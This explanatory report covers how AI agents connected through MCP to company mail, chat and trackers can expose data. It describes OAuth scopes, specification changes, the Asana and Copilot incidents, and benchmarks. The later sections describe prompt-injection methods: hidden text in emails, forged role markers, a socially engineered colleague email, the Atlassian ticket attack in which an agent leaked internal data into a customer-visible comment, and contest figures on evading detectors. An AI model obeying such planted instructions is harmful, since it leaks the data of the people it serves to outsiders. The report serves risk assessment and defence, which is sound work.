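# Connecting AI agents to company email and chat through MCP: how data can leak and how organisations assess the risk

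## How an AI agent is connected to company email, chat and project trackers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. With MCP, a company can let an AI system read its Gmail, post in its Slack or open tickets in its Jira without a separate integration for every pairing of application and service. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, the project's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), count more than 2,500 contributors since the launch.

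An agent is a language model that calls tools in several steps to carry out a task. The model runs inside a host, an AI application such as Claude or ChatGPT, and does not access the mailbox directly. The host connects it to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and pass the calls on to a service such as Gmail, Slack or Jira. A tool is one action that a server offers, such as searching mail or posting a message. Most office staff encounter a server as a connector, an integration in an AI product's directory that an administrator or user can switch on. Once it is on, company mail and messages travel between the service, the server, the host and the model, and anyone assessing the risk has to know what data passes at each step.

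### One request, step by step

Suppose a company has connected an AI agent to two servers, one for mail and one for chat, and an employee types "summarise this week's mail from our supplier and post it to the team channel".

The exchange starts before the employee types anything. The host asks each server for a list of its tools, and each server returns a definition for every tool it offers. Simplified, and adapted to mail from the weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition looks like this:

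```json
{
  "name": "search_mail",
  "description": "Search the user's mailbox and return matching messages",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from":  { "type": "string", "description": "Sender's address or domain" },
      "after": { "type": "string", "description": "Earliest date" }
    },
    "required": ["from"]
  }
}
```

The host puts the tool definitions into the model's context, which is all the text available to the model at a given moment. The model relies on the description, written by the server's developer, to work out what a tool does. Hiding instructions to the model in a description is called tool poisoning. A definition can also include tool annotations, labels such as "read-only", which the host must treat as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

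Once the employee's sentence arrives, the model picks `search_mail` and fills in the arguments. The host turns that choice into a message to the mail server:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_mail",
    "arguments": { "from": "supplier.example", "after": "2026-11-30" }
  }
}
```

The mail server queries the mail service and returns the matching messages as text. The model reads them, writes a summary and calls a second tool, `post_message`, on the chat server, passing it the channel and the summary. If two channels have similar names, the chat server can reply that it needs more input. The host then asks the employee and repeats the call with the answer. The chat server confirms the post once it is made.

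| Step | New text in the model's context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Host lists the tools | Names, descriptions and parameters | The servers' developers |
| Employee makes the request | One sentence | The employee |
| Mail search returns | The supplier's messages, with any quoted threads | The supplier, and anyone in those threads |
| Chat server replies | Confirmation of the post | The chat server's developers |

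After the third step, the model's context contains text from outside the company alongside the employee's instruction. The host also sends information out, first as search terms and then as a summary. An ordinary tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments and a few fields that identify the client and the protocol version. The chat server therefore receives the summary but not the emails it summarises, unless the model copies them into the arguments.

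The host determines whether the employee sees the summary before it is sent. Tools in MCP are "model-controlled", which means the model may select and call them by itself. According to Model Context Protocol, a person should always be able to refuse a call, and the host should show the inputs first, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Because "should" is weaker than "must" in a technical standard, a host that posts without asking may still conform.

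### Whose permissions the agent uses

Remote servers normally control access through OAuth, the standard behind the consent screens where a user allows one application to access another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies the sequence. The host first contacts the mail server without credentials. The server refuses the request and should name the permission it requires. The host then opens a browser window, where the employee signs in to an authorization server (the system that issues credentials) and approves the request. The authorization server sends back a short code, which the host exchanges for an access token. The host includes this token in every later request.

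An OAuth scope is a named permission that the token carries, such as `files:read` or `files:write`. A mail server might have separate scopes for reading and sending, and the sample request needs only permission to read mail and to post in chat. Scopes usually cover one kind of action across a whole account, so an agent that needs a week of one supplier's mail gets permission to read the whole mailbox.

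Permissions also tend to accumulate. When an agent first attempts something its token does not cover, the server can request a further scope, and the host should then request that scope together with all the earlier ones. If the server's first refusal names no scope, the host requests every scope the server lists. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose host cannot judge which scopes a service needs, but it also warns developers against listing every scope, because a thief who steals one broad token gets everything it covers. The two recommendations are compatible only if the developer has kept the list short, which a company can check before connecting the server.

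Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token meant for another recipient and to use a separate token for the service behind it, such as a mailbox. Forwarding the host's token would let callers bypass the server's own controls, and the mail service's logs might then misidentify who made the request. Some servers connect to another company's service under one fixed identity. The user's browser may remember an earlier approval of that identity, and an attacker who registers a new client can exploit this to gain access without a consent screen. These servers must therefore ask for consent for each client separately.

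So far the agent has acted as the employee. This is called delegated access, and it lets the agent reach whatever the employee can reach within the approved scopes. The alternative is a service account, which is an identity that belongs to the software. OAuth supports this by letting a client act on its own behalf. An administrator can restrict a service account to one shared mailbox and one channel, which is far less access than most employees have. But if the account can read every Jira project, anyone allowed to question the agent can effectively read every project too, whatever their own permissions. Delegated access avoids this problem but gives the agent as much reach as its user, which is considerable if the user is a finance director. The arrangements for identifying agents are still developing, and *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among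 the priorities for coming versions.

If a vendor hosts the server, company mail passes through the vendor's machines on its way to the model. A local server is a program that the host starts on the employee's own computer. It takes its credentials from the computer's settings instead of the OAuth sequence. Running the server locally removes one outside party, but the program normally runs with the employee's rights and may be able to read files unrelated to mail. The Model Context Protocol's guide requires a host that offers one-click installation to show the exact command before running it.

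Companies often do not know which local MCP servers they have. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor found servers that were not in the central inventory. Developers are early adopters, so the share among other staff is probably lower.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026. That number alone is not enough to tell how many lacked a login or held anything confidential.

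### The specification of 28 July 2026

The current version of the specification removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, host and server began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session identifier to keep track of what the agent had been doing. Peter Alexander, who proposed the removal, argued that server developers could not rely on sessions. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one session from launch until they closed, and almost no host resumed a session after a restart. Each request is now independent and carries its own protocol version and client details. Developers wanted the change for reliability and easier scaling, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

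A server that still needs to keep state between calls returns a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an argument. Suppose the chat server lets the agent prepare a message before posting it. The `create_draft` tool returns the handle `drf_8k2p`, and the model later passes that string to `post_draft`. The protocol treats the handle like any other text.

The handle is now part of the conversation, so people and programs that copy the conversation copy the handle too. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copy-paste buffers and the prompts of subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent hands parts of a task. Alexander compares handles to Google Doc IDs, which appear in web addresses and browser histories while a separate access list determines who can open the document. If the chat server accepted `drf_8k2p` from anyone, a colleague who received a pasted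 transcript could open or change the draft. The server therefore has to check on every call that the access token belongs to someone with a right to that draft. One way to do this, which Model Context Protocol recommends, is to store each handle under the user identity in the verified token, so that the same handle sent by another user does not open the draft.

Kale puts the danger more strongly and calls a handle that leaks through planted text "a valid credential". That is true if the server doesn't check that the handle belongs to the employee whose token came with it. It is also true if the server has no login, because anyone who has the handle can use it. For those servers, Alexander recommends a random string of at least 128 bits that expires after a limited time. On a server that does check, a stolen handle alone doesn't give access. The check doesn't help when planted text misleads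 the employee's own agent, because the handle then arrives with the right employee's token.

Sessions had much the same weakness. Alexander notes that the official Python development kit routed requests by session identifier alone, without checking that the same user had opened the session. Few developers had much code to rewrite. In a sample of 1,000 open-source server repositories, 90% did not refer to session identifiers in their application code, and 2.5% stored application data under them.

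The authorisation rules also changed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. When an authorization server's response names its issuer, the host must now compare that name with the one it recorded at the start. This blocks an attack in which a hostile authorization server obtains a code that an honest one issued. A host must also never reuse its credentials with a different authorization server. The specification deprecates the older method, which let any client register itself on the spot, in favour of a description that the client publishes at a web address it controls. This proves that the client controls the address, but for a desktop application it cannot prove which program on the computer receives the code.

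The Model Context Protocol cannot enforce many of its security requirements. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs, but no message in the protocol lets a company confirm that a server's developer has done any of this. Under the protocol's general principles, hosts must obtain explicit consent before they expose user data to a server, and must not send that data elsewhere without consent. The previous version already required this (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

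Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, a company that sells protection for such systems, made the same point shortly before the release. In *The New MCP Specification*, they argue that developers and operators are increasingly responsible for security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. For example, the metadata sent with each request is unsigned, so a caller can pose as an administrator with one line of text if the server doesn't verify the claim. They also cite a new option that copies tool arguments into web headers, where every proxy along the route can read them. The specification advises developers not to use this option for passwords or personal data, which on a mail server would rule out most search terms.

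Old and new versions of the protocol will coexist for some time, since a host that supports both can use the older one with a server that has not been updated. Delimarsky and Soria Parra plan two releases a year (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026), so a company that reviews a server against the July rules may need to review it again fairly soon.

### How much agents use these tools

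*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the broadest count of MCP tools. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gathered 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026, and used a language model to sort them by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage over the 16 months.

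"Usage" here means downloads of software packages, which Stein could match to 3,854 of the servers. Downloads don't measure how often a server is called after it is installed. The figures also leave out ready-made connectors inside chatbots, which is probably how most office staff use MCP. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads and office and administrative occupations for about 1%. Much of the growth in action tools came from those that operate a browser or a whole computer. The 65% is therefore weak evidence about how often company agents send email, though it is good evidence about what developers install.

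It may still be an early sign. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar connectors in April and August 2025. In Stein's data, the most downloaded high-stakes action server with worldwide use was one for Google Workspace, whose tools manage permissions and send email. Overall downloads are also growing quickly. Model Context Protocol reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase this year.

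### Prompt injection, exfiltration and the lethal trifecta

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads, and the text causes the model to follow that person's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named it after a similar attack on databases. A model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. In the sample request, a sentence in the supplier's email reaches the model in the same sequence as the employee's own. An injection may work once and fail the next time, because models do not respond identically every time.

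Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to someone outside the organisation. An agent can do it through any outbound action, meaning a tool call or automatic request that can carry information to another person or system. For example, it can send an email, or it can load an image or offer a link to click whose web address contains the data. Even without an attacker, an agent may disclose the supplier's prices by mistake if it posts the summary to a channel with outside guests.

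Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Someone who can get such an agent to read their text may be able to make it fetch the private data and send it out. A mail connector alone provides the first two, because a mailbox holds confidential correspondence and accepts messages from anyone who has the address. If the connector can also send mail, it provides all three. In the sample request, external communication depends on the chat server and on whether anyone outside the company can read what the agent posts there.

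## What company data is exposed when nobody is attacking

Every request to a connected agent passes company data to several other businesses, which can cause harm even without an attacker. The amount of harm depends on what data the agent can find and who receives it.

### What the three systems hold

A mailbox holds contracts and their drafts, price negotiations, legal advice, payroll queries and invoices with bank details. Some of this information belongs to others, such as a supplier that disclosed its prices under a confidentiality agreement. Access to a mailbox can also give access to other accounts, because many online services send password-reset links and login codes by email. Old links have usually expired, but an agent that can read new mail can read a new link before the mailbox's owner does.

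People write less carefully in chat, pasting in passwords, error logs and customers' records to solve a problem quickly, and the messages may stay searchable for years. Some of the most sensitive channels are those staff open during a security incident to discuss which systems are still vulnerable, which customers lost data and what the lawyers advise. An agent with delegated access may be able to read even a private channel if the user it acts for is a member.

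Project trackers can hold sensitive information even though most tickets describe routine work. A security ticket may explain an unfixed flaw and list the steps to reproduce it, which someone could use to break in. Trackers also hold launch dates, customer complaints and staff changes. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* lists discussions and uploaded files among the data companies keep in Asana, a project tracker. Files are easy to overlook in a review, so a company connecting its task list may not realise that it is also connecting every spreadsheet attached to a task.

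Employees can already open much of this material, but they seldom come across it, because to find a file by hand they have to suspect that it exists and guess what its author called it. An agent can run a dozen searches for one question, try synonyms and open every result. Some connectors offer semantic search, which matches by meaning instead of exact words, so a question about staffing costs can turn up an old spreadsheet of salaries called "Q3 final v2". Someone may have shared it with the whole company years ago because one colleague couldn't open it, then forgotten about it. The agent breaks no rule by reading the file, which had been protected only by being hard to find.

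Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software and not an MCP server, has a control for this problem called Restricted Content Discovery. It lets an administrator hide whole SharePoint sites (shared document stores) from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends it to every organisation that uses Copilot. The control may not apply to a different agent that a company connects to the same files. Correcting the permissions on the files protects them from both Copilot and the other agent.

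### Who receives the data in an ordinary request

Take again the employee who asks for a summary of a supplier's mail in the team channel. Each of the following receives something:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Mail service | The search terms (it already holds the mail) |
| Operator of the mail server | The search terms and the matching messages |
| Host's vendor | The request, the messages and the summary, usually in a saved conversation |
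| Model provider | The whole context, each time the model runs |
| Operator of the chat server, and the chat service | The channel's name and the summary |
| Members of the channel | The summary |

The model runs at least three times here, first to choose the search, then to write and post the summary, and finally to tell the employee it has finished. If the host sends the full context each time, as hosts commonly do, the model provider receives the supplier's messages twice.

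The summary also stays in the channel after the request is finished, under the chat workspace's permissions and retention rules. Deleting the original emails doesn't remove it, and colleagues who can't open the mailbox can search for it.

One company often fills several of these roles. Anthropic supplies both the Claude application and the model behind it, and Asana runs its own MCP server. Each company may also have its own suppliers. After an outage in November 2025, Asana (2025) disclosed that its MCP server relies on a storage service from Cloudflare, an infrastructure company few customers would have thought to ask about.

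The service behind a connector may also call a second AI model. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* covers all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory. It rates 386 of their 7,517 tools, belonging to 189 connectors, as highly likely to route requests through another AI service.

The title is stronger than the method supports. PromptArmor assessed the tools but does not report observing any traffic, and its text says only that the connectors "appear to" call a second AI. It also sells a service that monitors connectors and AI suppliers, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming. Still, the basic finding is plausible because many of the flagged tools are openly sold as AI features. Box's connector, for example, has tools that answer questions about a document, which requires some system to read it.

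The share of tools is much smaller than the share of connectors, about 5% against 39%. An administrator who can switch off individual tools may therefore be able to avoid the second AI and keep the rest of the connector. This won't always work, because PromptArmor flagged at least half the tools in 54 connectors. It flagged six of the eight tools in Glean's connector, which searches everything a company has connected to Glean.

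Of the 386 flagged tools, the 191 that search, summarise or transcribe matter most for mail, chat and trackers. The largest single group, 109 tools that generate images and other content, is less likely to handle correspondence. PromptArmor gives the example of Zoom's connector, which lets an agent search meetings in natural language. Zoom may pass the query to any of twelve subprocessors (companies it hires to process customer data), and it uses ten families of models. A query such as "what did we decide about the redundancies" is sensitive even if the search finds nothing.

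Other connectors put an intermediary between the host and the services. Jentic has a single MCP server that connects to more than 1,500 APIs and, according to PromptArmor, stores the credentials for them in a central vault. This keeps the credentials out of the model's context, but a fault at Jentic could expose many systems at once.

### Asana's MCP server in 2025

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 as an optional feature. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one customer's data to users at another, and it took the server offline. Asana told customers that the problem was "not a result of a hack or malicious activity", according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). The bug appears to date from the first release, so the exposure may have lasted 34 days.

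Lyons noted in The Register at the time that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error. NewsBites, a newsletter from the security-training institute SANS, attributed the fault to incomplete access control. Users could reach data from other customers' accounts, but only the types of data they had permission to see. Narrower OAuth scopes would have reduced the types of data at risk without fixing the fault, because a scope does not determine which customer's tasks the server returns.

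TechRadar reports that Asana told BleepingComputer the bug affected about 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers. That figure probably counts customers whose data could have leaked, not confirmed leaks, because Asana notified every organisation with at least one user of the MCP server. UpGuard reported no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. Customers who had never switched the feature on appear not to have been at risk.

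Asana notified affected customers of the problem on 16 June, twelve days after learning of it. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces the public status updates, in which Asana described the downtime from 5 June as "maintenance" and did not mention a bug until 16 June. The server returned on 17 June, and Asana reset all connections, so each customer had to reconnect manually.

Switching off the server stopped further exposure but could not retrieve data that agents had already fetched. If a task had reached another company's agent, the task's text would also have gone to that company's host and model provider, and perhaps into a summary in a channel. Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete any data that was not theirs, and offered them logs for their own users. This review is difficult because a reader may not notice that one sentence in an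 AI summary came from another company's project.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2026, a fault let Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, again a built-in assistant and not an MCP server, summarise emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders that company policy barred it from using. Companies can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from using anything with that label. Some organisations rely heavily on labels. The NHS, for instance, automatically enrols organisations that take up Copilot licences in its label policy, according to *Onboarding to M365 Copilot*.

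Office365ITPros tested the policy after the repair by sending a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Even a working policy may therefore reveal that a matching email exists.

Microsoft issued its advisory on 3 February and blamed a "code issue". Engineers found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours, according to a log of Microsoft alerts from that day described in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. A week later Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. The Stack could not establish whether that was when the fault began or when customers first reported it. Office365ITPros treats it as the date of the first reports, in which case the fault may be older. On 19 February Microsoft was still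 monitoring the repair as it reached the remaining customers, so some may have had the fault for four weeks or more.

Microsoft's public statement, which The Stack prints in full, gives no number of people or companies affected. The number of paid Copilot seats, 15 million, is a poor estimate because the fault mattered only where an organisation had set such a policy and someone had written labelled emails.

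In the statement, Microsoft stresses that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The first point makes this fault less serious than one that shows data to another company. The second is harder to accept, because the DLP policy determines whether Copilot may process an email at all, and Copilot did not follow it for two folders. Access controls only determine who may open an email, and Microsoft reports no failure there. A law firm that had promised a client to keep their correspondence out of AI systems would have broken that promise even if only the author of the emails saw the summary.

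Microsoft says the user had written the emails exposed to Copilot. But replies often quote the messages they answer, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read entire threads, including incoming mail. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations, but Microsoft did not answer.

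With MCP connectors, a label protects an email only if the software that reads the email checks the label. In a later notice to administrators, Microsoft lists products that will show users a message when a DLP policy withholds content, including Copilot in Teams, Outlook on the web and Edge. This doesn't establish that another vendor's agent will enforce the same label when it reads the mailbox through a connector. A company can find out by running the Project Bunny test in each folder and repeating it after updates.

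### What contracts and settings cover

A company normally has a data processing agreement with each supplier that handles personal data for it. The agreement sets out what the supplier may do with the data and which subprocessors it may use, and it may name the regions where the supplier processes the data. A connector moves data from one supplier to another, and each agreement usually covers only one supplier's handling of that data.

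Suppose a tracker's vendor promises to store and process tickets in the European Union. When an agent fetches a ticket, the text also goes to the host and the model provider, which the vendor's promise doesn't cover, so the company needs a separate commitment from each. If the tracker's own search tool calls a second AI, that supplier's location matters too. PromptArmor warns that the second model may run in a region the customer never approved, and that the service can replace the model without the customer noticing. A server does not have to name any of these companies in its tool definitions, so the customer has to check the vendor's list of subprocessors or ask the vendor.

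Retention settings have similar gaps. Even if the model provider agrees to delete prompts at once, the host may still keep the conversation, the operator of the MCP server may keep logs, and the chat service keeps the summary. UpGuard advises companies to log all requests, especially queries that a language model writes, because investigators need them after an incident. But a detailed log of an agent's mail searches is itself sensitive, so it needs its own access rules and deletion date.

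Customers can rarely check whether a provider deletes the data it promised to delete. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the security company Dragos tested this by sending two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. Dragos found breaches at three AI providers and cases where providers had ignored "zero data retention" settings. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts to many model suppliers, has since removed three providers, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

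Dragos tested suppliers that run AI models. It didn't test connectors, so its results don't show how often connector data leaks. The results matter most for tools that call a second AI, because the service chooses the supplier and the retention setting, and the customer may not see either.

A label or a contractual promise also depends on software that changes. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud division, told The Stack that most executives think they have met their duty of care once they apply a label. After the Copilot fault, he argued that security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". That is a little too strong, since a contract can still give a customer notice of a failure and a claim for damages, although it cannot undo the processing of an email.

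According to their documentation, the services leave much of the decision to the customer. Atlassian, which makes Jira, calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action" and lists precautions that it says are not exhaustive. This suggests that customers should not expect Atlassian to take responsibility for what an outside AI application does with a ticket, although the contract would determine this. Asana requires each user to authorise the outside application before it can read their data. Administrators can also block an application for the whole workspace, after which employees who try to connect it must send them a request. If administrators block it from the start, the company can check the application's agreement and subprocessors before the application receives any tickets.

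## How an outsider's email, message or ticket can redirect the agent

A company that vets an application and its subprocessors learns who will receive its data, but vetting does not limit who can write to the agent. Anyone with an employee's email address can send text to a mailbox the agent reads, and that text may contain a prompt injection.

### From a stranger's email to a tool call

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the day's unread mail, and one message is from a stranger. It starts with a few ordinary sentences about an invoice, then contains an instruction to forward last month's internal correspondence to an outside address. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives nearly the same example, with the instruction in hidden text.

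The stranger's message can pass the company's spam filter because it contains none of the malware, dangerous links or known scams that the filter looks for. When the employee makes the request, it enters the model's context along with the other messages. The model receives the characters rather than the displayed page, so it also receives any text the employee would not see in a mail program, such as white letters on a white background.

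The model then generates its next output from everything in the context. Usually that output is the summary, but if the injection works, it is a call to the tool that sends mail, with the stranger's address as the recipient. The mail server accepts the call because the employee's access token is valid and permits sending, and the call doesn't record where the instruction came from. The model can still write the summary afterwards, so an employee who sees only the final answer may notice nothing wrong.

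The attack can fail at several points. If the employee asks about one project, the search may not return the stranger's message unless the stranger has guessed the right words for the subject line. The model may ignore the instruction or mention it in the summary as something odd. If the host shows each outgoing message for approval, the employee can refuse it.

### Why models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

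Programmers largely solved the equivalent problem in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such second channel. The host does mark each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and model developers train their models to give tool results the least authority, an ordering OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has learned to respect them from examples. It therefore has a strong tendency to follow the ordering, but no code enforces the separation as it does in a database.

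Attackers can also forge the markers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. The top teams often typed imitation markers into their emails so that the text after them would look like a new request from the user. In the second round, the organisers removed such markers from incoming emails. A host can also remove them, but it cannot remove every sentence that asks for something.

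Many ordinary business emails contain requests, such as "please send the revised contract to Dana by Friday". An employee who tells the agent to deal with the inbox wants it to act on some of them, so an agent that ignored every instruction in an email would be safer but much less useful. To respond correctly, the agent has to work out who wrote the request, whether the writer was addressing the employee or the agent, and whether the employee would want the action taken.

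One of the successful emails in the contest reads like a note from a stressed colleague. "Nate" says the boss is yelling, asks the reader to send a confirmation using "that cool tool", and offers pizza and beer in return. The email contains no hidden text or technical language, so a filter that looks for phrases typical of attacks would have little to flag. Some system designs avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools, but this limits what the agent can do.

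### Where outsiders can write

Email is the obvious way in, but each connected service adds others.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | When it searches or summarises the mailbox |
| Attachment | The sender, and whoever wrote the file before that | When it opens the file |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | When the employee asks about the day's meetings |
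| Chat channel shared with another company | The other company's staff, and any agents they have connected | When it searches or summarises the channel |
| Support-portal ticket | Customers, or the public if the portal is open | When it sorts, summarises or answers tickets |
| Tracker comment | Contractors, partners, and software that copies in text from elsewhere | When it opens the ticket |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds web pages and code repositories, which matter if the agent can also browse or read source code.

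Letting the agent read only messages from colleagues removes the easiest attacks, but a colleague's message often contains someone else's text. If a salesperson forwards a customer's email, the customer's words arrive from an internal address. A web form may open a ticket automatically, in which case the tracker lists a trusted piece of software as the author of text a stranger typed. Someone reviewing a connector therefore has to ask who originally wrote the text, and the service may not record that.

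Researchers have shown attacks through several of these routes. An attack using the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a built-in assistant and not an MCP server, began with an email. In August 2025 Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity published an attack that did involve MCP. Injected text reached Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, through a Jira MCP server and could compromise the agent (Snyk Labs, 2025). Snyk Labs calls this a "0-click" attack, which is one that needs no mistaken action by the victim, such as following a link. A programmer who asks an agent to work on a ticket is using it as intended.

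### The Atlassian ticket demonstration

Three researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, used a support portal, through which outsiders can write to a company's staff, to attack an employee's agent via Atlassian's own MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* dates the server to May 2025, about a month before the researchers published their demonstration in June.

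*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. Posing as an outside customer, the researchers submitted a ticket that contained instructions for a language model. A support engineer then handled the ticket with Claude Sonnet, connected through the MCP server. The model followed the instructions, used the engineer's access to fetch internal data that the customer should not have seen, and wrote the data into the same ticket, where the customer could read it.

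A customer can create a ticket and read the answers to it, while the engineer can read much more. The agent processed the customer's text with the engineer's permissions, which gave the customer indirect access to everything the engineer could see, even though the customer's own permissions never changed. Stricter login checks on the MCP server would not have prevented the attack, because the customer never connected to it.

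Willison (2025) called it a classic case of the lethal trifecta. The private data and untrusted content are easy to identify, but the external communication is harder to spot because the agent sent no email and the data never left Jira. An administrator reviewing a list of tools might well class "add a comment to a ticket" as internal, even though the person reading the comment on a support portal can be the attacker.

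The demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often, because Waizel and colleagues report neither a success rate nor how many wordings they tried. The engineer could have stopped the comment if the host had displayed it and waited for approval, though someone who approves dozens of replies a day may not read each one closely. Cato also sells a product that inspects and blocks this kind of traffic. Its Google search found many Atlassian portals that attackers could target, which shows that many companies accept tickets online but not how many let an agent process them.

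Even so, the attack used only ordinary features, working as designed. Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks of using MCP clients and warns customers that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

Waizel and colleagues point out that a bot or an automated integration can take the engineer's place. This increases the risk because an attacker would not have to wait for a member of staff to ask for a summary. The attacker could submit one ticket after another until a wording worked, using the replies to see which wordings came close.

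They also describe a longer attack that they did not carry out. Someone takes over a partner's email account and submits a feature request containing instructions to add a comment to every open Jira issue. A product manager uses the agent to answer the request, which triggers the instructions. The comment links to a fake internal page, and a tester who opens it the next day gets malware on their computer. The first half is the tested attack with a different tool call. The second half needs a way to install malware when someone opens a page, which prompt injection does not provide. The comment is the useful part of the example, because staff would have little reason to distrust a link posted under a colleague's name in their own tracker.

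### What AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject measured

To find out how often such attacks succeed, researchers build test environments where they can repeat an attack many times. An influential one is *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its four simulated settings include an office workspace with email, calendar and files, and a Slack team. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how a test runs. The agent gets a harmless task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. The attacker places text where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and uses it to tell the agent to do something else, such as send calendar entries to an outside server. When the agent has finished, a program checks the state of the simulated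 accounts to see whether the entries were sent, which is more reliable than having another model judge the transcript.

AgentDojo's weakness is that its attacks use a few fixed templates. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, a simple text classifier is enough to limit attacks on AgentDojo to an 8% success rate. They designed the LLMail-Inject contest to produce more varied attacks, written by people competing for prize money.

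The contest simulated an email assistant with a tool for sending mail. The model received emails as text and chose tool calls, as it does behind an MCP server, although the contest did not use MCP or any real mailbox. A participant wrote one email, and a simulated user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of the ten latest messages or a question about a project. The attack succeeded if the assistant read the email, the defences did not flag it, and the assistant sent a message with exactly the required address and content. In the hardest of the four levels, the content was a profit forecast that the assistant had to find in another email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each attempt had passed, but they could not see the assistant's answers.

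The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The assistant ran on one of two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Rounded figures show where the attacks failed:

| Stage | Not flagged by a defence | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the assistant retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| It called the sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
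| The address was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| The content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails in the left-hand column count as successes, less than 1% of submissions. Another 21,400, in the right-hand column, produced exactly the message the attacker wanted and failed only because a defence flagged them. Detection therefore stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The flagged emails were also much more likely to trigger the tool, at about 19% against 4%. Emails explicit enough to control the model are easier to recognise, and disguising them tends to make them less effective.

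The success rate was below 1% per submission but much higher per team, because most submissions were failed drafts from people who kept revising. On the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got past the text classifier, and 32% got past a second language model that judged each email. With all the defences running together, 17% of teams still succeeded.

Contest teams that eventually succeeded had first failed an average of 89 times against the text classifier and 506 times against the judging model. These counts varied enormously, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded. Several hundred attempts is a serious obstacle for a person writing emails by hand but a minor one for a program. Abdelnabi and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques used in the contest, without revising those that failed. Ninety worked against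 GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2.

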